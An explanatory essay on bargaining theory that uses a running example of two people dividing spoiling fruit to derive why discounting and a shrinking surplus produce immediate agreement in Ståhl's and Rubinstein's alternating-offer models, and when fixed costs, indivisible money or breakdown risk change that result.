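# Why a shrinking pie makes early agreement valuable in bargaining

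## What waiting costs in a negotiation

In bargaining, two or more parties try to agree on how to share a gain that they can get only together. They all want some agreement but prefer different ones, and no agreement takes effect until all of them consent. Economists study how the parties divide the gain and whether they agree promptly, late or never. Timing matters because delay usually causes losses. Strikes stop production, goods spoil, and money that arrives next year is worth less than money today. Much of bargaining theory concerns how such losses affect when the parties agree and on what terms, and a two-round game is enough to show the basic effect.

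### A sum that shrinks from 100 to 60

Suppose Ruth and Karl own a load of fruit that would sell for 100 today and for 60 in a week. They cannot sell it until they agree how to divide the money. Ruth makes the first offer. If Karl accepts, they sell today and divide the 100 as she proposed. If he refuses, a week passes and Karl makes a final offer on how to divide the 60. If Ruth refuses that offer, the fruit rots and both get nothing.

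We can solve this game by starting at the end. In the second week Ruth has to choose between Karl's offer and nothing, so Karl can keep the whole 60. (The argument is the same if he leaves her a penny.) Karl therefore knows in the first week that refusing will bring him 60, so he turns down anything less and accepts 60 or more. Ruth can work this out too. She gets nothing if Karl refuses, and offering more than 60 gives away money needlessly, so she offers exactly 60. Karl accepts, and she keeps 40.

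Ruth keeps 40, the amount that delay would have destroyed, and Karl gets what he could have had by waiting. If the fruit were still worth 90 after a week, she would keep only 10; if its value fell to 20, she would keep 80. In each case they agree at once and lose nothing, but the amount they would have lost by waiting determines how they split the value.

Karl accepts an offer of exactly 60, even though he would do just as well by refusing. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of graduate lecture slides, explains why. If Karl accepted only offers above 60, Ruth would have no best offer, because she could always offer slightly less and still stay above 60. Both players can be doing their best only if Karl accepts 60 itself. Osborne also solves the game without losses from delay. If the fruit did not spoil, Karl would get all 100, but the date of agreement would be undetermined, since he would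 be as happy to take everything next week as today.

### The terms, using the same example

The pie, or surplus, is the total value the parties can share if they agree. For Ruth and Karl it is a sum of money, but often it is the difference between two valuations. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a seller who would accept £50,000 or more for her house and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. Their pie is £20,000, and each price between those two figures divides it differently.

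The discount factor, written δ, is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one round of delay. Here it is 0.6, and a surplus that loses value in this way with each round of disagreement is a shrinking pie. In continuous time economists use the discount rate r, the speed at which value is lost. Over a round of length Δ the two are linked by

δ = e^(−rΔ).

With a round of one week and δ = 0.6, r is about 0.51 per week. If Karl could make a counteroffer after one day, the same rate of spoilage would give a discount factor of about 0.93, and Ruth could keep only 7. The discount factor therefore depends on both how fast the fruit spoils and how long a counteroffer takes.

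Ruth and Karl swap the roles of proposer and responder after a refusal. A player's continuation value is what that player expects to get, valued today, if the current offer is rejected. In the first week, Karl's continuation value is 60 and Ruth's is zero. The pie is 100, so agreeing today gives them 40 more in total than a refusal would.

The responder accepts the first offer, so their agreement is immediate and they lose nothing to delay. The deal is also efficient, meaning that no other deal, at any date, would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Efficiency in this sense doesn't depend on fairness, so any division of the full 100 today is efficient, even one that gives Karl nothing.

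Ruth could calculate her offer only because the game has complete information, meaning that both players know all the payoffs, discount factors and rules. Suppose instead that Karl, who runs the cold store, has private information, in that only he knows whether the fruit will be worth 60 or 80 next week. Ruth can offer 80 and be sure of keeping 20, or offer 60 and keep 40 if the figure is 60 but nothing if it is 80. If she thinks 60 is more likely, she does better on average by offering 60, but Karl will sometimes refuse and the fruit will lose value. He cannot prevent this by telling her the figure is 80, because he would want her to believe that even if it were 60. Muthoo describes costly delays, such as strikes and wars, as a way for a party to credibly convey what only it knows.

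### What "early agreement is valuable" can mean

Ruth and Karl do better as a pair by agreeing early, because they have 100 to divide today and only 60 next week. For any split of the 60, some split of the 100 would give each of them more. The same holds for a wage settlement reached after weeks of lost production, or a peace treaty signed on terms that were available before the war. The larger total does not determine who receives the gain.

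Each of them also prefers to get a given share sooner. In Muthoo's example, buyer and seller would both rather trade at £62,000 today than at the same price tomorrow. This preference is only guaranteed if the terms stay the same. Karl prefers half the pie today to half next week, but he also prefers 60 next week to 50 today, and he would be right to turn the 50 down.

A player may still gain from being able to wait. Karl receives 60 because he could have held out for a week, though he never does. Muthoo's general principle is that a player's share grows with their patience relative to the other player's, and he extends it to anything that makes disagreement easier to endure. A union with a large strike fund or a firm with a full warehouse can expect better terms. His example is Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain, which had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before it took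 on the miners' union. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) ran bargaining games in which each round of disagreement delayed payment by a week or a month. They used random assignment to create differences in patience between subjects and found that patience was a significant source of bargaining power.

Karl would gain nothing by using his power to refuse Ruth's offer of 60. He would then get 60 at best, and she would lose her 40.

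### Impatience and spoilage

The fruit loses value physically. Money usually does not, but people still prefer to have it sooner. The usual way to model this preference is to keep the pie at its original size and multiply each player's later payoff by a discount factor. When both players have the same factor, this is equivalent to shrinking the pie. If Ruth and Karl were dividing 100 in cash, and each valued next week's money at 0.6 of today's, a second-round division of 70 and 30 would be worth 42 and 18 to them now. They would get the same payoffs from splitting 60 worth of fruit in the same proportions. Every division in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, so the solution is also the same.

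Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011) use this equivalence in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* by writing a common discount factor into the size of the pie, which is 1 in the first round and δ in the second. They interpret the loss as goods perishing or as inflation. With a deadline of two rounds, the first proposer offers δ and keeps 1 − δ, and the other side accepts. This generalizes the fruit example.

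The equivalence fails when the players' discount factors differ, because spoilage reduces the value of both players' shares by the same proportion, while impatience may reduce one more than the other. The table shows what an equal split is worth today if it comes one round late. Without the delay, each player would have 50.

| What happens during the delay | Value to Ruth | Value to Karl | Loss to Ruth | Loss to Karl |
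|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pie shrinks from 100 to 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| The pie stays at 100; both have δ = 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| The pie stays at 100; Ruth has δ = 0.9, Karl has δ = 0.6 | 45 | 30 | 5 | 20 |

In the last row, Karl loses four times as much as Ruth from the same week's delay. Ruth's greater patience does not earn her a better deal in the two-round game. In Osborne's solution with separate discount factors, the first proposer offers the responder's discount factor times the pie and keeps the rest, so Ruth still offers 60. Her own discount factor has no effect because she would get nothing in the second week, which is worth zero at any discount factor. If Karl's factor rose to 0.9, she would have to offer him 90. Only Karl's factor matters here because he makes the last offer. In longer games, where both players can expect to make further offers, both factors matter.

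### Why empty threats have to be excluded

The backward solution assumes more than Nash equilibrium, the more familiar requirement that each player's plan be a best reply to the other's. In the fruit example, Nash equilibrium alone rules out very little.

Suppose Ruth plans to refuse every offer in the second week. Karl then expects nothing from waiting, so accepting 5 today is a best reply. If he plans to accept 5 but nothing lower, Ruth's best reply is to offer 5 and keep 95. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works for any other figure. If Karl insists on 90, for example, Ruth can do no better than offer 90. Every division of the 100 is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome.

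Delay is possible too. Suppose Ruth demands everything in the first week and accepts no less than 30 in the second, while Karl refuses every first-week offer and then proposes that they take 30 each. These plans are also best replies to each other. Each player gets 30 in the second week, when each could have had 50 in the first.

All these equilibria depend on threats that the players would have no reason to carry out. If Karl offered Ruth 10 in the second week, she would take it, because otherwise she would get nothing. If she offered him 70 in the first week, he would accept regardless of his plan, because refusing can never bring him more than 60. Nash equilibrium allows such threats because no one has to act on them while both players keep to their plans. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's plan is a best reply at every point the game could reach,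 including those it never reaches. In the two-round game, only the division of 40 and 60 meets this condition.

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, makes the same case for bargaining with no final round. For any division, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to always propose that division and refuse anything less than their share in it. But if a player expects 50 in the next round and has a discount factor of 0.6, waiting is worth only 30 today, so the player would lose by refusing 45, as the strategy requires.

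Subgame perfection narrows the possible outcomes only when players lose something by waiting. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Lecture G-08*, consider a game in which one player makes all the offers, the rounds never run out and neither player minds delay. Any division can be a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome. A responder who insists on 50 loses nothing by refusing 49, because 50 tomorrow is as good as 50 today. Endless disagreement is also possible in equilibrium, if both players expect that any concession by the proposer will be followed by complete surrender. Osborne and Rubinstein then add only discounting. Refusing 49 to get 50 a round later becomes a mistake for anyone who loses more than two per cent of value per round, and even with milder discounting it is a mistake to refuse an offer that falls short by a small enough amount. Applied repeatedly, this reasoning lowers what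 the responder can demand until only one equilibrium remains, in which the proposer gets the whole pie immediately. Muthoo makes the practical point more loosely, saying that negotiators who lose nothing by haggling have no incentive to compromise and are likely to end in deadlock.

### Theory, experiments and field records

In the fruit example, the proof that agreement comes at once assumes that both players know all the figures, care only about their own money and see through empty threats. Real people may not meet these premises. Osborne and Rubinstein note that in the simplest game, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the proposer should take everything, yet many experimental results lie around an equal split or a split of two thirds to one third. They attribute this mainly to the assumption that players care only about their own money, since people also care about fairness and may prefer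 nothing to an insulting offer. If a proposer misjudges what the other side will find insulting, the offer is refused, and in a game with further rounds that refusal delays agreement.

In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the size of the pie, how fast it shrinks and the order of offers. If two randomly assigned groups face different costs of delay and bargain differently, the difference in costs is the cause. Experiments are therefore the best test of whether a higher cost of delay changes offers or leads to earlier agreement. The experimenter has much less control over what subjects want and what they believe about each other, so a rejected offer can have several explanations even when the sums of money are common knowledge.

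Records of strikes, lawsuits and sales show how long negotiators take when the stakes are their own, and sometimes how much the delay cost them. They seldom include continuation values, which are what each side expected to get if bargaining went on. A six-week strike might have come from a firm's private knowledge of its profits, from promises that union leaders had made in public, or from both. Quick settlements are also hard to interpret, because the parties may have feared the cost of delay or may have had little to disagree about.

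## Why alternating offers end in immediate agreement

Ruth had to give Karl 60 of the 100 because he would make the last offer. If the fruit kept for a third week and she could make an offer then, she would have the stronger position, and a fourth week would favor Karl again. Many negotiations have no fixed last round. The standard model for such cases has two players who take turns making offers for as long as they like. If both have complete information and lose a constant fraction of value each round, the responder accepts the first offer.

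### Adding rounds before a known end

Ingolf Ståhl of the Stockholm School of Economics was the first to analyze alternating offers in this way, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). A 1974 notice of his book *Bargaining Theory* (1972) in the Danish journal Nationaløkonomisk Tidsskrift lists three practical questions he had in mind: how many of its own shares a company should pay for each share of a company it is buying, how two companies can agree to divide a market, and how taxes on profits and wages affect pay talks. Ståhl solved games with a last round by working backward from it, as in the fruit example.

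The calculation is short when both players have the same discount factor δ. Take a pie of size 1 and write P_n for the share of the player who makes the first offer in a game of n rounds. With one round, the proposer takes everything, so P_1 = 1. With more rounds, a responder who refuses becomes the first proposer in a game that is one round shorter. That position is worth δ times P_(n−1) today, so the proposer offers exactly this amount and keeps the rest:

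P_n = 1 − δP_(n−1).

Starting from P_1 = 1, the first proposer gets 1 − δ in two rounds, 1 − δ + δ² in three and 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ in four. The sum of this series is

P_n = (1 − (−δ)^n)/(1 + δ).

The table gives the shares for δ = 0.9. The players agree in the first round in every row.

| Rounds | Who would make the last offer | First proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First proposer | 100% | 0% |
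| 2 | Responder | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | First proposer | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | Responder | 18.1% | 81.9% |
| 5 | First proposer | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 10 | Responder | 34.3% | 65.7% |
| 11 | First proposer | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 50 | Responder | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 51 | First proposer | 52.9% | 47.1% |

The shares swing so widely because each proposer can keep the amount that a refusal of their offer would destroy, just as Ruth kept 40, and whoever makes the last offer can also keep everything that remains. In the five-round game, the first refusal would destroy 10% of the original pie, and the next three would destroy 9%, 8.1% and 7.3%, leaving 65.6% for the last round. The first proposer would make the first, third and fifth offers, and so gets 10 + 8.1 + 65.6, or 83.7%. The responder gets 9 + 7.3, or 16.3%.

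Adding a round transfers most of what would have been left of the pie in the last round to the other player. If a fraction δ of the pie survives each round, going from n to n + 1 rounds changes the first proposer's share by δ^n. With δ = 0.9, that is about 35 percentage points between 10 and 11 rounds but only half a point between 50 and 51, because hardly any of the pie would survive that long. As the number of rounds grows, the first proposer's share approaches 1/(1 + δ), or 52.6%. It stays above one half because the players take turns keeping the losses that early agreement avoids, and each loss the first proposer keeps is slightly larger than the next one, which the responder keeps.

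The last offer can matter even when there are many rounds. *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1992), a later treatment of his finite game, keeps the deadline at one week and divides the week into rounds. Suppose Ruth and Karl could exchange hundreds of offers during the week in which the fruit falls from 100 to 60, and had to sell by the end of it. The losses along the way would add up to 40, and each player could keep about half of that. Whoever had the last offer could also keep the remaining 60, for a total of about 80. More frequent offers would not weaken this advantage, because 60 would still be left at the deadline.

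The same backward method works when the players' discount factors differ. Suppose the first proposer's is 0.6 and the responder's is 0.4. In a two-round game, the opening offer again equals the responder's discount factor, 40%.

With three rounds, the first proposer would take everything in the last. In the second round, the responder would therefore have to leave the first proposer 60% and could keep 40%. To the responder, 40% a round from now is worth 0.4 × 40% today, so the opening offer is only 16%. The first proposer's own patience now matters too, because it determines how much the responder would have to offer in the second round. With δ1 for the first proposer and δ2 for the responder, the opening offer is δ2 in two rounds and δ2(1 − δ1) in three. Experimenters have tested both predictions. The opening offer is 25.6% with four rounds and 19.8% with five, and it settles near 21% as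 more rounds are added.

### Removing the last round

Backward reasoning needs a starting point. Ståhl also studied games of unlimited length, but as Binmore and colleagues explain, he assumed that the players' attitudes to delay change over time. At some critical date one of them would rather give in than continue, whatever might happen afterward, and he could work backward from that date. The game in Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) has no such date. The players take turns making offers until one player accepts. Nobody is bound by an offer after the other side has refused it, and players who never agree get nothing.

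Rubinstein assumed that each player prefers a larger share to a smaller one, and would rather have a given share sooner than later, and later rather than never. Only the length of a wait matters, so someone who prefers 50 now to 55 a round later would make the same choice if both dates were ten rounds further off. Preferences do not jump when the shares change slightly. Finally, the more a player stands to receive, the more compensation they need for waiting another round. A constant discount factor δ meets all these conditions. At δ = 0.8, a player would give up 40 today only for at least 50 in the next round, and 80 only for at least 100, so the required compensation rises from 10 to 20. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs a player a fixed sum, with very different results.

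Since there is no last round, every round in which player 1 proposes opens exactly the same game, and the same is true of player 2. Osborne therefore begins by looking for an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same offer and always accepts the same minimum. Let x be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y player 1's share when player 2 proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the responder indifferent between accepting and waiting:

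1 − x = δ2(1 − y)

y = δ1x

The left side of the first equation is what player 2 gets by accepting, and the right side is what player 2 would get by refusing and proposing a round later. The second equation is the same comparison for player 1. Replacing y with δ1x in the first equation gives 1 − x = δ2 − δ1δ2x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

Suppose Ruth (player 1) and Karl (player 2) are dividing 100 in cash, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. Ruth makes the first offer, and her share is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 71%, which leaves 28.6 for Karl. Karl gains nothing by refusing. He would make the next offer and keep 35.7, giving Ruth 64.3, but 35.7 a round later is worth only 28.6 to him today.

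Neither can do better by changing plans. If Ruth offered less than 28.6, Karl would refuse, and she would get 64.3 a round later, which is worth 57.9 to her now. If she offered more, he would accept, and she would keep less than she could have. When Karl proposes, she is right to refuse 60, since waiting one round for 71.4 is worth 64.3 to her. Osborne shows that checking single departures like these is enough in this game, even though the players could depart from their strategies many times.

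Each player now gets a larger share by being more patient. If Ruth's discount factor rose from 0.9 to 0.99 while Karl's stayed at 0.8, her share would rise from 71% to 96%. If hers fell to 0.5, she would get a third. When both have the same factor, the formula for her share reduces to 1/(1 + δ), which is also where it settled in the long finite games. Going first is a large advantage when each round of delay destroys much of the value. If the fruit lost 40% of its value every week without ever rotting completely (δ = 0.6), Ruth would keep 62.5 instead of the 40 she got in the two-round game. With δ = 0.99, she would keep only 50.3.

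### Ruling out every other equilibrium

The two equations identify one equilibrium, but there might be others in which the players' plans depend on what has already happened. For example, Karl might become more demanding after a low offer. Some economists consider only equilibria with fixed plans because they are simpler. Binmore and colleagues object that this also restricts what the players can believe. If Ruth's fixed plan is to offer an equal split but she has demanded 60 every time so far, Karl would still have to expect an equal split in the next round.

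Rubinstein's proof covers all possible plans. Rasmusen (2001) points out that it is difficult because Rubinstein wanted it to work for any costs of delay that meet his assumptions. Shaked and Sutton (1984) give a simpler proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. They studied a firm that bargains with its workers and can, with some friction, replace them with outsiders, but their method applies directly to Ruth and Karl.

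They set limits on what a player could get in any equilibrium, rather than looking for the equilibria themselves. Let M1 be the most that Ruth gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium of the game in which she makes the first offer, and m1 the least. Let M2 and m2 be the same limits for Karl in the game in which he makes the first offer. All four are shares of a pie of size 1.

Start with the least that Ruth can get. If Karl refuses her offer, he opens the next round and can expect M2 at best, which is worth δ2M2 today. He must therefore accept any offer above δ2M2, whatever has happened before. Ruth can always make such an offer, so

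m1 ≥ 1 − δ2M2.

Now consider the most that Karl can get when he proposes. Ruth can refuse, open the next round and get at least m1, which is worth δ1m1 when she refuses. No outcome, early or late, gives the two of them payoffs that add up to more than 1 in today's value. If Ruth gets at least δ1m1, Karl cannot get more than the rest:

M2 ≤ 1 − δ1m1.

Combining the two inequalities removes M2. The result is m1 ≥ 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2m1, or

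m1 ≥ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives m2 ≥ 1 − δ1M1 and M1 ≤ 1 − δ2m2. Together these imply that M1 is at most (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). Ruth's lowest equilibrium payoff is at least this number and her highest is at most this number, so the two are equal. Karl's lowest and highest payoffs are equal for the same reason.

We can also narrow the limits on Ruth's share step by step, starting with 0 and 100. Karl can get at most 100 in the round he opens, which is worth 80 to him today, so Ruth is sure of at least 20. The most she might expect after refusing an offer from Karl is all 100. He would then have to give her 90 in his round and could keep 10, which is worth 8 to him a round earlier, so she can get at most 92. Repeating the argument with 20 and 92 as the limits narrows the range again.

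| Times through the argument | Ruth gets at least | Ruth gets at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 34.4 | 86.2 |
| 3 | 44.8 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| 20 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

These limits are also the solutions of finite games. Ruth would get 20 in a two-round game, where Karl makes the last offer, and 92 in a three-round game, where she does. The most extreme outcome the players can expect in the distant future is that one of them takes everything, and discounting reduces what even that is worth today. Each pass multiplies the remaining range by δ1δ2, here 0.72. If neither player minded waiting, the product would be 1 and the range would never narrow.

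The limits also rule out delay. Every equilibrium must give Ruth 71.4. If Karl refused her first offer in equilibrium, he would open the second round, where his payoff must be 35.7, leaving Ruth at most 64.3. That is worth 57.9 to her today, which is less than 71.4, so no equilibrium can begin with a refusal. The same argument applies at the start of any later round, including rounds the players reach only by mistake.

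### Why some offer beats waiting for both

If Karl refuses, his continuation value is 28.6 and Ruth's is 57.9. These add up to 86.4, so by waiting one round the two of them would lose 13.6 of the 100 they could divide today. Any offer to Karl from 28.6 to 42.1 would therefore leave both at least as well off as a refusal, and any offer strictly inside that range would make both better off. Ruth picks the lowest offer he will accept, so she gets the 57.9 she could have had by waiting plus the whole 13.6 saved by agreeing now.

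As in the fruit example, nobody actually loses the 13.6, but the prospect of losing it determines the split. If Karl's discount factor rose from 0.8 to 0.9, Ruth would have to offer him 47.4 instead of 28.6, and they would still agree immediately. An observer could therefore detect the change in the loss from delay only from the terms of the agreement.

Osborne warns that this comparison alone does not guarantee prompt agreement, even when both players lose by waiting and know all the facts. Some variants of the game with complete information have subgame perfect equilibria with delay. The comparison works only if Karl's continuation value does not depend on the offer he has just refused. Suppose he expected to get nearly everything after refusing one offer and much less after refusing another. Ruth might then have no acceptable offer that was also good for her, even though both would lose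 by waiting. This could happen if the game that follows a refusal had several equilibria, because the one the players moved to could depend on the offer Karl refused. Shaked and Sutton's limits rule this out by leaving only one possible value for Karl's next round.

### Shorter waits between offers

The advantage of making the first offer comes from the time it takes to reply to it. If both players can respond quickly, a refusal destroys little, so the first proposer has little to keep. To work out the limit, write each discount factor in terms of a discount rate, with δ1 equal to e^(−r1Δ) and δ2 equal to e^(−r2Δ), where Δ is the time between offers. Player 1's share becomes

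x = (1 − e^(−r2Δ))/(1 − e^(−(r1+r2)Δ)).

When Δ is very small, the numerator is close to r2Δ and the denominator to (r1 + r2)Δ. The Δ cancels, so player 1's share tends to r2/(r1 + r2).

Suppose Ruth's discount factor of 0.9 and Karl's of 0.8 apply to a week's delay. Their discount rates are then about 0.105 and 0.223 per week. The table shows how Ruth's share changes as they exchange offers more often.

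| Time between offers | Ruth's share if she makes the first offer | Ruth's share if Karl makes it |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| One day | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| One hour | 67.9% | 67.9% |

With hourly offers, it makes almost no difference who goes first. Karl's discount rate is still about twice Ruth's, so she gets about twice as much as he does. With equal rates, they would split the money equally. As offers become more frequent, the loss from a single refusal becomes negligible, but the ratio of the two players' losses stays the same, and the limiting shares depend only on that ratio.

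The game has only one equilibrium, however small the loss per round, unlike games where delay causes no loss. The calculation assumes no deadline.

### Money in whole cents

So far, Ruth and Karl could divide the pie as finely as they liked. Van Damme, Selten and Winter showed in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit* (1989) that this assumption matters a great deal when offers follow each other quickly. In their example, the sum is $50,000, offers are one minute apart, the interest rate is 10% a year and the smallest unit is one cent. Waiting a minute for the whole sum costs slightly less than a cent.

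Suppose Ruth and Karl are dividing $50,000, and Ruth always demands $40,000 while Karl always demands $10,000. If money were perfectly divisible, Ruth could ask for a tiny fraction of a cent more, and Karl would agree because he would lose more than that by waiting a minute. This reasoning rules out all but one division in Rubinstein's model. But if they can only divide the money into whole cents, Ruth has to ask for at least one cent more. Karl is right to refuse the remaining $9,999.99, because he loses only about a fifth of a cent by waiting a minute for $10,000. Neither player can gain by changing their demand, and the same is true of every other division.

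Delay becomes possible too. Suppose the players expect to agree in round 20, and until then each proposer demands everything. If Ruth made a more generous offer in round 5, both would switch to the equilibrium in which Karl gets the whole sum. Karl would therefore refuse her offer and collect everything a minute later. Karl would lose everything in the same way if he conceded, so neither does, and they wait until round 20. They could both have done better by agreeing on the same terms at the start.

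A known last round would not restore moderate shares in this setting. Van Damme and colleagues find that the player who makes the last offer then gets almost the entire sum, however many rounds come before it. A responder who expects all but a cent in the next round will reject anything less today if waiting a minute costs less than a cent, and the same reasoning applies in every earlier round, back to the first.

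How much this matters depends on how the loss from one round compares with the smallest unit. The argument that supports every division works only for sums up to $876 when offers are an hour apart, and up to $36.50 when they are a day apart. Larger sums may also have several equilibria, but van Damme and colleagues show that if both players have the same discount factor δ, the gap between a player's best and worst equilibrium payoffs is less than the smallest unit divided by 1 − δ. For Ruth and Karl's fruit, which loses 40% of its value each week, this limit is 2.5 cents. As the smallest unit approaches zero, all the equilibrium payoffs approach Rubinstein's solution.

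Van Damme and colleagues conclude that Rubinstein's model is unbalanced because it takes account of a tiny interest loss but ignores an equally tiny unit of money. Binmore and colleagues find the same problem when players divide a dollar into whole cents and lose less than 1% per round. They are less worried because they think people usually notice small differences in money more readily than in discount factors. Van Damme and colleagues also doubt that such small amounts affect real bargaining. The dispute matters little for a strike that costs a firm a week's production, where one round of delay is worth far more than a cent. But it weakens the case for applying the limit of very frequent offers to real negotiations, because the uniqueness of the equilibrium there depends on differences too small to pay out.

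### Conditions on the theorem

Rubinstein did not show that people reach agreement quickly, or that the terms they reach are fair. Binmore and colleagues say that theories of this kind contribute little to the question of what a just agreement would be. They also do not expect the theory to be much help to someone who wants to negotiate better.

When three or more players must all consent to a division, they may still agree immediately, but the theory no longer predicts how they will divide the pie. Osborne extends the game to this case and finds that, for every possible division, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players agree on it immediately. Only one equilibrium has each player always making the same offer and applying the same rule to other players' offers, but Osborne sees no clear reason to prefer it.

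Rubinstein expected bargaining to last longer when players do not know each other's costs of delay. Ruth faced a similar difficulty when only Karl knew what the fruit would be worth in a week. Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985) studies a case where player 2 is one of two types and player 1 does not know which. He showed that a particular class of equilibria typically contains only one, which depends on how likely player 1 initially thinks each type is.

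## Which costs of delay produce immediate agreement

In the standard model, each round of delay reduces whatever a player will receive by a constant fraction. Other costs work differently. A lawyer charges the same fee for a meeting however much the client stands to gain, a third party may end the talks, and people may mind a delay that starts today more than one that starts next month. Some of these costs make delay possible even with alternating offers and complete information.

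### A fixed cost per round

Suppose Ruth and Karl are dividing 100 in cash and do not mind waiting, but every refusal costs Ruth 1 and Karl 2. Rubinstein solved this case too, and Binmore and colleagues report that the player with the lower cost gets the whole pie when making the first offer. If the player with the higher cost makes the first offer, that player keeps only an amount equal to the other's cost. Ruth therefore gets 100 if she makes the first offer and 99 if Karl does.

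To see why, suppose both expected Ruth to get 50 whenever she proposes. In the round before, Karl would have to offer her 49, because waiting costs her 1, and he could keep 51. A round earlier still, that 51 is worth 49 to him, because waiting costs him 2, so Ruth could offer him 49 and keep 51. These two steps raise her share by 1, the difference between their costs, and repeating them raises it by 1 each time until she gets everything. A deadline protects Karl only if it is near. If he would make the last offer, Ruth gets 2 in a game of two rounds and 3 in a game of four, but all 100 in a game of 198.

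Discounting stops this process because Karl loses a percentage of his share by waiting, so he loses less as his share falls. A fixed cost of 2 is the same whether he expects 50 or 5. The size of the difference between their fixed costs doesn't matter. Ruth would still take everything if a refusal cost her 1 and Karl 1.01, whereas a similarly small difference in discount rates would leave them close to an equal split when offers are frequent.

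If the costs are equal, the process never starts. Suppose Ruth and Karl are dividing 100, each refusal costs both players 10, and Ruth gets 60 when she proposes. Karl must then offer her 50 when it is his turn, which leaves him 50. That is worth 40 to him a round earlier, so Ruth must offer him 40 when she proposes, and she keeps 60 as assumed. The same reasoning holds for any opening share for Ruth from 10 to 100, so each of these divisions is an equilibrium.

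With so many equilibria, the players can use one to punish a departure from another, and this makes delay possible. Suppose Ruth opens by demanding all 100, Karl refuses, and they split the money equally in the second round. The delay costs each of them 10, so each ends up with 40. Ruth could try to settle earlier by offering Karl 60 at the start. But if both players expect any such offer to be followed by the equilibrium that is worst for her, Karl can refuse it and take all 100 in the next round, which is worth 90 to him now. To settle at once, she would have to offer him 90 and keep 10, which is less than the 40 she gets by waiting, so she still opens by demanding everything.

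This delay requires Ruth to get at least 20 in the second round, or she would do better by conceding in the first. Karl needs at least 10, or he would accept nothing at once. The pie must therefore be at least three times the cost of a round to each player, which is the condition that Binmore and colleagues give. A smaller cost allows longer delays, which can waste more of the pie. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) gives the longest delay as (K − c)/(2c) rounds, rounded down, for a pie of size K and a cost of c to each player. At a cost of 10 that is four rounds, which destroy 80 of the 100. At a cost of 1 it is 49 rounds, which destroy 98.

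Schweighofer-Kodritsch also shows that the player with the higher cost can end up worse off than with no deal. In Muthoo's example, the buyer would pay up to £70,000 for the house. If she has the higher haggling cost and the rules allow prices above £70,000, the seller can charge the highest price allowed, because refusing costs her money and she can end the talks only by agreeing. If she may walk away when responding to an offer, the price falls to £70,000. She no longer loses by bargaining, but the seller still takes the whole surplus.

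The extreme result occurs when a player is impatient even for an agreement that brings nothing. A player who discounts only money does not care whether a payoff of zero arrives now or later. Someone who dislikes haggling does care, and Schweighofer-Kodritsch finds that this impatience can matter under ordinary discounting too. For example, if the buyer has a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller has one of 0.99, the buyer pays more than the good is worth to her when she values an end to the haggling at more than 9% of the surplus.

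The right to leave can also strengthen a demand. *The prevalence of take-it-or-leave-it offers* (Kambe, 2025) studies games with a last round, fixed costs and no discounting. A proposer who expects to gain little as the responder in the next round would rather quit than continue after a refusal. The other side knows this, so it accepts a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### A chance that the talks collapse

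Now suppose that delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal, but after each refusal there is a 10% chance that the talks end with no deal. If Karl expects 50 in the next round, he has a 90% chance of reaching it, so he accepts 45 today. With a breakdown risk of p, the factor 1 − p replaces the discount factor. Ruth's opening share is 1/(1 + 0.9), or 52.6%, the same as if both players had a discount factor of 0.9, and agreement is again immediate.

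Both players face the same risk, so neither can be the more patient one. They may still differ in how much they fear a collapse and in what it would leave them. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, used this difference to clarify an older theory. In 1950 John Nash had proposed that two rational bargainers would choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains,

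(u1 − q1)(u2 − q2),

where u1 and u2 are the players' utilities from the agreement and q1 and q2 their utilities from disagreement. Nash's formula leaves open which kind of disagreement q1 and q2 describe. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky found that the equilibrium approaches a Nash solution in both versions of the game as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but that the two versions call for different utilities and different disagreement payoffs.

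When the pressure to agree comes from the risk that talks will break down, q1 and q2 are what the players would have after a breakdown. If Ruth would have 20 and Karl nothing, the solution gives her 60 and him 40. The product of their gains is then 40 × 40, or 1,600, compared with 30 × 50, or 1,500, for an equal split. The utilities describe the players' attitudes to risk. Suppose a breakdown would leave both with nothing, Ruth is neutral toward risk, and Karl is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the money he receives. Karl gets only a third of the pie because he will give up a lot to avoid a small chance of losing everything.

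When the pressure comes from impatience, the disagreement payoffs are what the players receive while they go on disagreeing. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives the example of a strike, where these are the incomes of the workers and the firm during the strike. Differences in patience enter as exponents, and the solution maximizes

u1^(1/r1) × u2^(1/r2)

when perpetual disagreement is worth zero. With the weekly discount rates used earlier, about 0.105 for Ruth and 0.223 for Karl, this gives her 67.9%, the limit of the alternating-offer game.

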